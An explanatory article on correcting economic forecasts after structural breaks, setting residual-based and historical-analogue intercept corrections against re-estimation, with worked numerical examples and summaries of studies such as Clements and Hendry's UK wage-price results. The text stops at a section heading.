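# Correcting a forecast by historical analogy after a structural break, compared with re-estimating the model

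## What a model's intercept does and why a structural break makes forecasts miss

A forecasting model is an equation, or a set of equations, whose coefficients a forecaster estimates from past data. Central banks, finance ministries and commercial forecasters use such models to predict output, inflation, unemployment and many other series. A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, so that a model estimated on earlier data no longer describes it. Wars, new laws, financial crises and sudden changes in economic policy can all cause one. When a model starts to miss, the forecaster can apply an intercept correction, which adds an amount to the model's forecast and leaves its other coefficients as estimated. The amount can come from the model's latest errors or from a past episode that the forecaster judges similar, such as an earlier recession. Alternatively, the forecaster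 can re-estimate the model by fitting the coefficients again as new data arrive.

Economic forecasters have faced this problem almost from the start. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) cites a warning from October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, that the economic relations of 1935–39 might no longer exist.

### How a regression produces a forecast

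A regression with one explanatory variable has the form

yₜ = a + b·xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where y is the series to forecast, x is another series whose value the forecaster has one period earlier, and e is noise that nobody can predict. The slope b gives the change in y that goes with a one-unit change in x. The intercept a fixes the height of the line. Least squares, the usual method of estimation, picks the a and b that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, a residual being the gap between an observed value of y and the value on the fitted line for that period. In any least-squares regression with an intercept the residuals average exactly zero over the sample. If they averaged 0.4, raising a by 0.4 would improve the fit, so the estimate of a would already include it.

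Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and the latest x is 3. The forecast is 2.5. The forecast error is always the outcome minus the forecast, so if y turns out to be 2.1, the error is −0.4. A negative error means the forecast was too high. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster has, and the horizon is the number of periods ahead. Because official figures appear late, forecasters often also need a nowcast, which is an estimate for the current period made before its official figure comes out.

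Castle and her co-authors write the same line around averages, which makes the role of the intercept easier to see:

yₜ = m + b·(xₜ₋₁ − k) + eₜ

Here k is the average of x, and m, which equals a + b·k, is the average of y. If x averages 2 in the example above, m is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The slope term now averages zero because x's deviations from its average cancel out, so m alone sets the average level of the series. Adding some amount to the intercept raises every one-step forecast by that amount, whatever x is.

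### A series whose mean falls by three

The running example is a series with mean 2 and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. A forecaster observes it for 100 periods and fits a model with only an intercept. Least squares sets the intercept at the sample average, which will usually lie within 0.2 of the true mean, so we can take it to be exactly 2. The forecast is then 2 at every horizon, and 95 percent of outcomes should fall between about 0 and 4.

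From period 101 the mean is −1 and the noise is unchanged. This is a location shift, a break that moves the average level or growth rate of a series. If the forecaster changes nothing, each error equals −3 plus noise, so an error is positive only when the noise exceeds 3, which happens about once in 740 periods. Ten errors in a row will nearly always all be negative, which would happen about once in a thousand tries without a break. Only about 15 percent of outcomes still fall inside the old 95 percent range.

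The intercept summarises the first 100 periods, so the forecast stays too high and the errors keep their sign until the forecaster changes the intercept. Castle and her co-authors prove the same for the regression with explanatory variables, even if the forecaster had found the exact equation that generated the data before the break.

### Bias, variance and the mean squared forecast error

The average forecast error is the bias. The variance of the errors measures how widely they scatter around that average. The usual summary of accuracy, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), is the average of the squared errors, and it combines the two:

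MSFE = bias² + variance

Each error is the bias B plus a deviation d, so its square is B² + 2Bd + d². The deviations average zero by definition, so the middle term drops out of the average, and the MSFE is B² plus the average of d², which is the variance. For example, errors of −4, −2, −3.5 and −2.5 have a bias of −3 and a variance of 0.625, so their MSFE is 9 + 0.625 = 9.625. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same figure.

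In the running example, the MSFE is 0 + 1 = 1 before the break and 9 + 1 = 10 after it. The out-of-date intercept accounts for 9 of the 10, and noise for the rest. Real cases are usually less extreme. Castle and her co-authors fitted an autoregression, a regression of a series on its own past values, to annual UK output growth up to the end of 2007, and used it to forecast one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011. The bias was −1.13 percentage points and the root MSFE was 1.65, so squared bias made up a little under half of the MSFE.

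An intercept correction can remove bias but not noise, and any correction that uses noisy data adds some variance. Correcting is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces squared bias by more than it increases variance.

### Kinds of break

A series can also change in ways other than a lasting location shift. The mean may instead move gradually to its new value over several periods. A temporary shock may move the series for only a period or two. The slopes may also change, so that y responds differently to x while the average of y stays the same. The table gives the average error and the MSFE of an unchanged forecast in the first four periods of each case. The slope case adds to the example a variable x with variance 1, whose coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.5.

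| Change after period 100 | Average error, periods 101 to 104 | MSFE, periods 101 to 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean falls by 3 and stays there | −3, −3, −3, −3 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Mean falls by 1 a period for three periods | −1, −2, −3, −3 | 2, 5, 10, 10 |
| Mean falls by 3 for one period only | −3, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
| Slope changes, mean of y unchanged | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

In period 101 a lasting shift and a temporary shock look alike but call for opposite responses. A forecaster who takes 3 off the intercept after a one-period shock will make an error of +3 on average in the next period. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Forecasts with Quarterly Macroeconomic Models*, give the example of a dock strike, which lowers imports while it lasts and then pushes them above normal as the backlog clears. Figures near the forecast origin are also the least reliable. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability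 and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, warns that a recent error may reflect a data mistake, which a forecaster who reads it as a location shift will carry into later forecasts.

In practice, most shifts are probably gradual. Castle and her co-authors expect even a sudden break to affect the data gradually in an economy where this quarter's values depend on last quarter's.

### Why location shifts do most of the damage

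A change in slope causes a forecast error equal to that change times the distance of x from its average. That distance is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so these errors go both ways and add variance without bias. A shift in the mean adds its full amount to every forecast error, always with the same sign.

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, illustrated the difference with simulated data for two variables, each depending on the previous values of both. They first changed every intercept and slope by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the noise, but chose the changes so that the long-run means stayed the same. The plotted series looked almost identical to those with no break. They then moved only the means, by three standard deviations, and the break was obvious in the plot. A three-standard-deviation shift that lasted one period was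 also obvious.

Their simulation shows what can happen, but it doesn't measure how often economies break in one way or the other. Slope changes can also harm forecasts. If x is 3 above its average at the forecast origin, a fall of 1 in the slope produces an error of −3, as large as in the running example, and the error lasts as long as x stays at that level. Many slope changes also move the average of y, which makes them location shifts. In the regression above, with a at 1 and x averaging 2, suppose the slope drops from 0.5 to −1 and a does not change. The average of y goes from 2 to 1 − 2 = −1, a fall of 3. For the forecasts, it matters whether the average of y has moved, not which coefficient moved it.

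Clements and Hendry define forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than the model's past fit, or its earlier forecasting record, would suggest. A model that leaves out a relevant variable forecasts less accurately, but as long as nothing changes, this is not forecast failure, because the omission worsens the model's past fit to the same degree. If the left-out variable shifts, however, forecasts can go wrong even without a break in the model's own equation.

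### Models that return to an old equilibrium

Many economic models contain a long-run relationship, for instance between consumers' spending and their income, and pull their forecasts back towards it. These are equilibrium-correction models. A minimal version is

change in yₜ = −0.5·(yₜ₋₁ − 2) + eₜ

in which half of any gap between y and its equilibrium of 2 closes each period. Let the equilibrium fall to −1. The series goes from 2 to 0.5, then to −0.25, then to −0.625 on average, and settles near −1. A forecaster who keeps the old equation and forecasts one period ahead will be too high by 1.5 every time. Once y has reached −1, the equation treats that value as 3 below normal and yields a forecast of 0.5, a rebound that does not come. At longer horizons it is worse: forecasts from −1 run 0.5, 1.25, 1.625 and on towards 2, so the average error approaches −3.

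Economists used to call these error-correction models. Clements and Hendry changed the name because, after the equilibrium shifts, the models return to the old equilibrium instead of correcting errors.

UK money demand is a clear example. From 1984 British banks paid interest on ordinary retail deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. People then gave up less interest by holding M1, a narrow measure of the money stock, so they held more of it. Clements and Hendry used a four-variable model that was estimated on data up to mid-1985 and had no term for the new interest rate. Its equation for M1 had been stable for almost a decade. Over the next four years, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts showed real M1 falling, but real M1 rose faster than at any time on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95 percent intervals.

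Forecasters at the UK Treasury had similar trouble with consumer spending. In *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, an interview published by Ericsson (2016), the Oxford econometrician David Hendry traces the trouble to the Building Societies Act of 1986, which made credit easier to get. Consumers borrowed and, for about three years, spent more than they earned. The Treasury's equations implied that spending would return to its old ratio to income, so they forecast a fall while spending rose. Hendry, who had helped develop this kind of equation, accepted part of the blame.

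### Two responses, and two sources for the size of a shift

No method prevents the first miss after a break that nobody foresaw, so the choice of method matters for the forecasts that follow. A forecaster who shifts the intercept assumes that the mean has moved and the slopes have not changed. Such a break is called a partial structural change, because only some of the coefficients change, whereas in a pure structural change all of them do (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*).

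In the running example the right shift is −3, but the forecaster has to estimate it. A residual-based correction estimates it from the model's own latest errors. This requires at least one bad error, which contains noise: the first outcome after the break might be −1.8 or 0.1, which would put the shift at −3.8 or −1.9. An analogue correction instead borrows the estimated effect of a completed past episode, called the donor episode, using what happened then or the errors the model made. It can start before any new error has come in, for example on the day a bank fails, but its accuracy depends on how closely the two episodes resemble each other.

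Re-estimation needs no judgement about the size of the shift, but it takes time. Recursive estimation uses all the data, so one hundred old observations outweigh a handful of new ones, and the estimated mean moves down slowly. A forecaster can speed this up by using a rolling window of the latest observations, using only post-break data, or using similarity weighting, which gives more weight to past observations that resemble the period to be forecast.

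### Where the practice came from

Forecasters were adjusting intercepts long before anyone had a theory of why it should help. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil discussed the practice in 1961. In 1971 Lawrence Klein, who built some of the first large models of the American economy, wrote that "add factors" might improve forecasts, though by Hendry's account he gave no theory of why. Haitovsky and his co-authors described the practice in 1974 as "constant adjustments". Forecasters at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had a mechanical rule based on the average of the last two residuals, but also adjusted by judgement.

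By the 1980s the main forecasting teams in Britain and the United States routinely published adjusted forecasts, and academic opinion was mostly critical. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, noted in 1990 that critics of large models took the adjustments as evidence that the models were not credible. Hendry, also a sceptic, asked at a 1985 workshop with Federal Reserve economists why anyone would adjust the forecasts of a good model, but he later changed his mind. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) worked out when an adjustment helps. If the constant term has shifted once, before the forecast origin, adding the model's latest residual at every step ahead removes the bias but increases the forecast-error variance.

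## Correcting a forecast with the model's own latest errors

In the running example, the model forecasts 2, so if the first outcome after the break is −1.8, the error is −3.8. The simplest residual-based correction adds that error to the next forecast, which becomes 2 − 3.8 = −1.8. The corrected forecast equals the last outcome because this model has only an intercept. In a regression with explanatory variables, the corrected forecast would still respond to the latest x.

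### The break-even rule

Let δ be the size of a lasting shift and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The latest error is δ + eₜ, where eₜ is that period's noise. Without a correction the next error will be δ + eₜ₊₁. With one, the shift cancels:

corrected error = (δ + eₜ₊₁) − (δ + eₜ) = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

The bias has gone, but the noise of two periods is now in the error. If the noise in one period is independent of the noise in the next, the variances add up:

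MSFE without correction = δ² + σ²

MSFE with correction = 2σ²

The correction therefore lowers the MSFE only if δ² is larger than σ², that is, if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise. In the running example the shift is three standard deviations and the MSFE falls from 10 to 2. For a shift of half a standard deviation it would rise from 1.25 to 2, and with no shift it would double from 1 to 2. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (2008) describes the same result by saying that adding the last residual replaces the forecast error with its change from one period to the next.

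Averaging several errors reduces the added noise. The average of n post-break errors contains noise with variance σ²/n, so the MSFE is σ²(1 + 1/n) and the break-even shift drops to σ/√n. With four errors, the MSFE in the running example is 1.25, and correcting lowers the MSFE if the shift exceeds half a standard deviation.

However, all n errors have to come from after the break. One period after the break, three of the last four errors come from before it and average zero, so the average of all four recovers only a quarter of the shift. The table gives the MSFE of the next forecast in the running example.

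| Outcomes seen since the break | No correction | Last error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6.31 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

A forecaster who always averages four errors does worse for two periods than one who uses only the last, and better from then on.

### When the shock was temporary

Suppose instead that the mean falls by 3 in period 101 and is back at 2 in period 102. The error in period 101 is −3 plus noise, exactly as before. A forecaster who adds it to the forecast for period 102 will make an error of

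e₁₀₂ − (−3 + e₁₀₁) = 3 + e₁₀₂ − e₁₀₁

which has a bias of 3 and a variance of 2. The MSFE is 11, against 1 for a forecaster who did nothing.

Whether to correct therefore depends on p, the probability that the shift will last. In the running example, the expected MSFE is 10p + (1 − p) without a correction and 2p + 11(1 − p) with one, so correcting is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. In general, p has to exceed ½ + σ²/(2δ²). This threshold is close to one half for very large shifts. It is 1 for a shift of exactly one standard deviation, where correcting breaks even only if the shift is certain to last.

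Adding only part of the error is a simple way to hedge against misjudging whether the shift will last. Adding half gives a bias of −1.5 if the shift lasts and +1.5 if it doesn't, with a variance of 1.25 in both cases.

| Correction | MSFE if the shift lasts | MSFE if it lasted one period | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Half the last error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All of the last error | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |

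Another option is to run both the corrected and uncorrected forecasts and combine them. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that weights each by its realised losses, so a harmful correction gets less weight as outcomes come in.

### Why one or two errors cannot settle the question

A lasting shift and a one-period shock look alike at first, so the forecaster has to wait for the second error to tell them apart. In the running example, that error has a mean of −3 if the shift has lasted and 0 if it hasn't, and a forecaster who uses −1.5 as the cutoff will be wrong about 7 percent of the time. If the shift is only one standard deviation, a forecaster using the best cutoff will be wrong 31 percent of the time.

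Two bad errors in a row could come from a permanent shift or from a shock that lasts two quarters. The same is true of any longer run of errors, because the shock could be about to end.

Formal break tests have the same limit, and some others near the end of the sample. The best-known is the Chow test, which compares a model's fit with and without a break at a given date. When the date is unknown, the researcher computes the test for many dates and uses the largest value or an average. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the search has to leave out dates close to either end because too few observations remain there to estimate the coefficients. The manual cites a recommendation to drop 15 percent at each end when the researcher has no better information. With 100 quarters of data, that excludes the last 15, which are the ones the forecaster cares about.

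Other tests are designed for changes at the end of the sample. Andrews's *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* extends Chow's test to cases with as few as one observation after the possible change. A single observation is enough to detect most large shifts but few small ones. If a forecaster flags any error larger than 1.96 standard deviations, this rule will detect a shift of three standard deviations in its first period 85 percent of the time, but a shift of one standard deviation only 17 percent of the time. Averaging four post-break errors raises the 17 percent to about 52 percent. The rule also flags a temporary shock of three standard deviations 85 percent of the time, so a flag doesn't show whether the change will last.

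McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, studied tests for a break in the intercept when few observations follow it. In simulations, the tests lost power as the break moved closer to the end of the sample, and they sometimes needed large samples to work reasonably well. McCracken also proved that if the researcher tests at a fixed fraction of the sample, say three quarters of the way through, the number of post-break observations must grow faster than the square root of the sample size for the probability of detecting the break to approach one. Power is highest when the researcher tests at the true break date.

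A break can also be real and still too small to be worth modelling. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test for that question. They compare a forecast that uses all the data with one that uses only post-break data, and ask which has the lower expected MSFE. When the model has only an intercept and the break date is known, the two are equally accurate if

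δ² = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the break. With 100 old observations and one new one, the break-even shift is 1.005σ, nearly the same as for a correction with one error.

Their test checks whether the break is larger than this break-even size, whereas a standard test checks whether it is larger than zero. This raises the 5 percent critical value from 3.84 to 7.00. Because the statistics are squared, a shift has to be about 2.65 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Boot and Pick applied the test to a large set of monthly US economic series and found breaks that matter for forecasting two to three times less often than a standard test did. Forecasts that accounted for only those breaks also had a lower average MSFE than forecasts that accounted for the breaks found by the standard test.

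### What outside knowledge adds

A forecaster who knows why the model missed has information that the errors don't contain. The cause may give the date of the break, which makes a test more powerful and shows which errors to average. It may also indicate how long the shift will last. A new law normally stays in force until a legislature changes it, so when British banks began paying interest on ordinary deposits, there was good reason to expect money demand to stay higher. A strike, by contrast, is temporary. Such knowledge moves p towards 1 or 0. Hendry points out that forecasters also correct for events they anticipate but have not built into the model, before any error has occurred.

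The pandemic lockdowns are a case where the cause was obvious from the start. Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024), in *Getting Back on Track*, looked at Norwegian household consumption, which fell by almost 20 percent in the first half of 2020 while income kept rising. They estimated a model of consumption, income and wealth and marked the nine quarters from the start of 2020 to the start of 2022 as special. They chose these quarters from the dates of the infection-control measures and the unusual behaviour of consumption while the measures were in force, and then compared three treatments:

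- The first model treated each extreme value as affecting that quarter alone, and in effect replaced it with the model's own prediction. Statisticians call such a value an additive outlier.
- Another treated each extreme value as a shock to the equation, which then works its way through later quarters. This is an innovational outlier.
- The last made no adjustment.

The additive treatment gave the best forecasts of consumption after the pandemic, and its advantage was largest when the data included one normal quarter after the special quarters. Consumption had returned quickly to its earlier path, as the additive treatment assumes. Boug and his co-authors think the innovational treatment may suit financial crises, wars or natural disasters better, since recovery from those can be slow.

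They waited until the pandemic was over to pick the nine quarters, though. A forecaster at the end of 2020 knew that lockdowns were temporary but did not know that restrictions would return with the Omicron variant a year later. Clements and Hendry (2010) note more generally in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that breaks are usually easier to understand afterwards than while they are happening.

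### Four ways to spread a correction over several periods

So far the forecasts have been for one period ahead. For longer horizons a forecaster has to decide how much of the latest error to add at each step. In their 1996 paper Clements and Hendry work out four answers for a system of several variables. The logic is the same with one variable that depends on its own previous value:

yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

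The equilibrium-correction example from the previous section has this form, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. When its equilibrium falls from 2 to −1, the intercept a falls from 1 to −0.5, so δ is −1.5.

An intercept that is wrong by δ does more damage at longer horizons, because each step's mistake feeds into the next. The bias of the uncorrected forecast h periods ahead is S·δ, where

S = 1 + b + b² + … + bʰ⁻¹

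Noise builds up too. The variance of the uncorrected forecast error is V = σ²(1 + b² + b⁴ + … + b²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾). Now suppose that a correction ends up adding K times the latest error to the forecast for period h. The latest error is δ + eₜ, so

bias = (S − K)·δ

variance = V + K²σ²

The four time profiles differ only in K.

- **Constant:** the forecaster adds the full error at every step, and the model's dynamics accumulate it. K equals S.
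- **First period only:** the forecaster adds the error to the one-step forecast and lets the model carry it forward. K is bʰ⁻¹, which fades towards zero.
- **Target horizon only:** the forecaster leaves the earlier steps alone and adds the full error to the h-step forecast. K is 1.
- **Tapering:** the forecaster adds the full error at the first step, c times the error at the second, c² times at the third, and so on, with c below 1. K is cʰ⁻¹ + b·cʰ⁻² + … + bʰ⁻¹.

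(The variance formula that Clements and Hendry print for tapering seems to contain a misprint, since it gives no added variance when c is 1, where tapering becomes the constant profile. The expression here follows from their forecast equation.)

One period ahead, K is 1 for all four, and they give the same forecast. Four periods ahead, they differ a good deal. The table uses the example above, with σ = 1 and, for tapering, c = 0.5.

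| Profile | K at four periods | Bias | Variance | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −2.81 | 1.33 | 9.24 |
| Constant | 1.875 | 0 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| First period only | 0.125 | −2.63 | 1.34 | 8.23 |
| Target horizon only | 1 | −1.31 | 2.33 | 4.05 |
| Tapering | 0.5 | −2.06 | 1.58 | 5.83 |

Only the constant profile removes all the bias, but it also adds the most variance. In this example, adding the error only at the target horizon gives a slightly lower MSFE because the intercept shift is just 1.5 standard deviations. Once the shift exceeds about 1.8, the constant profile has the lowest MSFE of the four. Clements and Hendry show that this holds generally for a large enough shift, since the bias left by the other profiles grows with δ. They also show that the constant profile is unbiased only if the intercept alone has changed. If the slope of a time trend has also shifted,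 some bias remains.

With the constant profile, the shift again has to exceed one standard deviation of the noise for the correction to help, whatever the horizon, because the correction removes a squared bias of S²δ² and adds S²σ² to the variance. The amount the forecaster can lose does depend on the horizon. If b is 1, as in an equation that explains only the change in a series, S equals h. Twelve periods ahead, the noise gives a variance of 12σ², and a constant correction based on one error adds 144σ².

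### UK wages, prices and unemployment after 1979

Clements and Hendry tried the profiles on quarterly British data for hourly earnings, retail prices and the unemployment rate, using a system that the econometrician Grayham Mizon had studied. In this equilibrium-correction model, a long-run relationship between the three series entered the earnings and price equations. That relationship seems to have changed after 1979, with the recession of 1979–81 and the change in economic policy under Margaret Thatcher.

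They estimated the model once, on data up to the fourth quarter of 1979, and kept the coefficients. They then moved the forecast origin forward a quarter at a time to the end of 1992, forecasting 1 to 12 quarters ahead at each origin. This gave 53 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 42 at the longest. They compared these with forecasts from a model in differences, which explains the quarterly changes in the three series by their past changes. That model has no long-run relationship, so its forecasts do not return to an old equilibrium.

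One quarter ahead, the uncorrected equilibrium-correction model overpredicted earnings growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points, when actual growth averaged about 2 percent a quarter. The model in differences overpredicted it by 0.4 points. When Clements and Hendry deleted the long-run terms from the equilibrium-correction model, its bias also fell to 0.4 points, which suggests that the outdated equilibrium caused the extra bias.

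They based corrections on either the latest error or the average of the latest four. The next table gives results for the levels of the series, with the average error before the slash and the standard deviation after it. Errors are in units of 100 times the natural logarithm, which is close to percent for small errors. They corrected only the earnings and price equations in the rows for the constant profile, and all three equations in the rows for the first-period profile.

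| Series and forecast | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earnings** | | | | |
| Model in differences | −0.4 / 1.2 | −1.9 / 2.6 | −4.6 / 2.5 | −7.0 / 2.8 |
| Equilibrium-correction model | −0.9 / 1.4 | −3.6 / 3.8 | −6.8 / 4.4 | −8.9 / 3.7 |
| Constant, last error | −0.1 / 1.2 | −0.9 / 4.4 | −2.5 / 8.4 | −3.2 / 12.2 |
| Constant, last four | −0.2 / 1.1 | −1.3 / 2.9 | −3.0 / 4.9 | −4.1 / 8.0 |
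| First period, last error | −0.1 / 1.2 | −3.0 / 3.3 | −6.5 / 4.2 | −8.7 / 3.8 |
| First period, last four | −0.2 / 1.1 | −3.1 / 3.2 | −6.5 / 4.1 | −8.8 / 3.6 |
| **Prices** | | | | |
| Model in differences | −0.2 / 0.8 | −1.3 / 1.8 | −3.4 / 2.7 | −5.4 / 3.3 |
| Equilibrium-correction model | 0.4 / 1.2 | under 0.1 / 3.4 | −2.4 / 4.6 | −5.5 / 5.0 |
| Constant, last error | under 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 4.3 | 0.2 / 9.3 | 0.5 / 15.2 |
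| Constant, last four | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 0.2 / 6.4 | 0.1 / 10.6 |
| First period, last error | under 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 3.3 | −1.8 / 4.7 | −4.9 / 5.3 |
| First period, last four | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 3.2 | −1.9 / 4.7 | −5.0 / 5.3 |
| **Unemployment** | | | | |
| Model in differences | 0.1 / 2.8 | −2.0 / 15.2 | −9.9 / 31.4 | −23.6 / 40.9 |
| Equilibrium-correction model | −0.5 / 2.3 | −6.5 / 14.1 | −21.2 / 28.5 | −41.4 / 38.1 |
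| Constant, last error | −0.5 / 2.3 | −4.8 / 13.3 | −16.6 / 26.8 | −34.1 / 34.6 |
| Constant, last four | −0.5 / 2.3 | −5.1 / 13.6 | −17.2 / 26.8 | −35.4 / 34.1 |
| First period, last error | under 0.1 / 2.6 | −4.3 / 12.9 | −18.2 / 26.8 | −37.5 / 37.0 |
| First period, last four | 0.1 / 2.5 | −4.1 / 14.1 | −17.6 / 28.0 | −37.5 / 38.1 |

The earnings rows match the theory closely. A constant correction based on the last error cut the bias at 12 quarters from −8.9 to −3.2 but more than tripled the standard deviation. The root MSFE, which combines the two, rose from 9.6 to 12.6. Averaging the last four errors left slightly more bias but added much less noise, giving a root MSFE of 9.0. A correction applied only in the first period had almost no effect after two years.

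The uncorrected model's price forecasts a year ahead had almost no bias, and correcting them with the last error only raised the standard deviation from 3.4 to 4.3. At 12 quarters, both constant corrections made the price forecasts clearly worse.

Clements and Hendry's main measure was the sum of the three MSFEs. On that measure, the uncorrected model was over 40 percent worse than the model in differences at 12 quarters. When they corrected all three equations using the average of four errors, the corrected model beat the model in differences at horizons up to 10 quarters, and by about 20 percent at short horizons. They had to halve the unemployment correction each quarter because a constant correction made the errors much larger, as one would expect for an equation entirely in changes.

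However, the summed measure depends mostly on unemployment, whose errors are much larger than the others and make up about 86 percent of the uncorrected model's total at four quarters. For earnings alone, the constant correction with four errors was about as accurate as the model in differences at four quarters (root MSFE of 3.2 for each) and less accurate at eight and twelve. The corrections also helped less when Clements and Hendry measured accuracy on the quarterly changes instead of the levels.

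Both models in the comparison kept their 1979 coefficients for 13 years, so the results are evidence that correcting a forecast can beat leaving it uncorrected, but not that it beats re-estimating the model as data arrive.

### The horizon and the time since the shift

Adding the model's latest one-step error to a forecast removes all the bias only when the forecast is for one step ahead. *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts* (Chevillon, 2008) analyses a correction that uses an error with the same horizon as the forecast. To correct a forecast for four quarters ahead, the forecaster works out what the model would have forecast for today from data up to four quarters ago, subtracts that from today's actual value, and adds the difference to the new forecast.

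If there are at least four quarters of data since the shift, including the current one, the four-quarter error contains the whole accumulated bias and the corrected forecast is unbiased. In general, the forecast is unbiased if the horizon is no longer than the number of post-break observations. In the example with b = 0.5, the unbiased forecast has an MSFE four periods ahead of 2V, or 2.66, against 4.84 for the constant profile with one error. With only one observation since the shift, a bias of −1.31 remains and the MSFE is 4.38. The correction therefore improves as post-break observations accumulate, until their number equals the horizon.

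Chevillon tested these ideas on quarterly inflation, industrial production, output and interest rates from 1959 to 1999 for six of the G7 countries. He re-estimated an autoregression on a rolling window of 40 quarters. He computed multi-quarter forecasts both by iterating the one-quarter equation and by fitting a separate equation for each horizon (direct forecasting). He also added a horizon-matched correction to both kinds of forecast.

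Across 22 series and four horizons, one of the corrected forecasts was the most accurate in 71 of 88 cases. The corrected iterated forecast did best two quarters ahead, where it was the most accurate for 15 of the 22 series. Five quarters ahead, the corrected direct forecast was the most accurate for 13. The plain iterated forecast was the most accurate only for German interest rates, which had the most recent breaks, on average seven quarters before the forecast origin.

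These counts are rough evidence because they come from averages of accuracy ratios, and a few near-zero denominators can inflate those averages. One ratio, for Japanese output growth, is 79, which can hardly be a typical gain.

### When the errors stop being persistent

A correction can also help without any shift in the mean, if errors tend to persist from one period to the next. If the correlation between successive errors is ρ and the forecaster adds half the last error, the MSFE is (1.25 − ρ) times the uncorrected MSFE, so the correction helps if ρ is above 0.25. Adding the whole error helps if ρ is above 0.5.

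Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, apply this correction to averages of several forecasts. They start with a well-known example from 1969, in which the average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953 had an MSFE of 150, against 188 for the better of the two. The average's errors in consecutive months had a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of each month's error to the next month's forecast lowers the MSFE to 103.

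The persistence can disappear, though. Liu and Vasnev simulated the errors of two forecasters over 120 periods, changed the persistence of the errors after period 60, and repeated this 5,000 times for each case. One correction always added half the last error of the averaged forecast. The other re-estimated the best fraction every period from all past errors. The table gives each correction's MSFE after the change, divided by the MSFE without correction, so a figure above 1 means that the correction made the forecasts less accurate.

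| Persistence of the two forecasters' errors | Half, first 12 periods | Estimated, first 12 periods | Half, all 60 periods | Estimated, all 60 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Falls for one forecaster only, from 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When persistence fell for both forecasters, correcting raised the MSFE by 11 percent with the fixed fraction and 21 percent with the estimated one. The formula above implies a similar increase of 10 percent for the fixed fraction, because the averaged error has a correlation of about 0.15 when persistence is 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated fraction did worse because it still reflected the earlier, more persistent errors. Over all 120 periods, however, both corrections lowered the MSFE by about a quarter, so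 a forecaster who judged them by their full record would not have noticed that they had become harmful.

Liu and Vasnev also corrected the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Adding about half of the last error often improved the forecasts for the next quarter. Most of the gain disappeared at a horizon of four quarters, or when the latest error was not yet available and the forecaster had to use an older one.

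## Building a correction from a past episode

A forecaster can make an analogue correction before the first post-break error comes in, using the errors the model made, or would have made, in a similar past episode. In *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information*, Lundquist and Eck (2024) call a correction for an expected event "discretionary" and one that responds to past errors "automated". An analogue correction is discretionary because someone has to decide that the two episodes are alike, but the steps that follow are mechanical.

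### The procedure

Suppose the intercept-only model from the running example forecasts 2 for each of the next three quarters, and the forecaster learns that a large bank has failed.

1. Name the mechanism that the two episodes seem to share. Here, banks stop lending, and firms and households then cut their spending.
2. Pick a completed episode in which that mechanism was at work, such as an earlier banking crisis.
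3. Decide which past date corresponds to today. If output has not yet fallen, that is the last quarter before output fell in the earlier crisis.
4. Fit the same model to the data up to that date and forecast the quarters that followed. Suppose the average was higher then, and the forecasts were 2.5 each quarter.
5. Record the error at each horizon. If the outcomes were −0.7, 0.1 and 1.3, the errors were −3.2, −2.4 and −1.2.
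6. Decide whether to use these errors as they are or to scale them.
7. Add them to today's forecasts. Without scaling, the corrected forecasts are −1.2, −0.4 and 0.8.

A computer can also pick the episode. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in times of crises*, Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2023) divide a series into blocks, search for the past blocks closest to the latest one and forecast from what came next. Their forecasts for 1999–2015, made with the data available at each date, were more accurate than those from several kinds of standard model, most clearly in the Great Recession. In *Discussion*, a comment on an early version, Zimic (2017) suggested making one forecast from each matched block by adding the model's error after that block to its current forecast. The spread of these forecasts would show the uncertainty. Because the search compares only numbers, it cannot react to a bank failure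 until the failure affects the data.

### Alignment, data and scale

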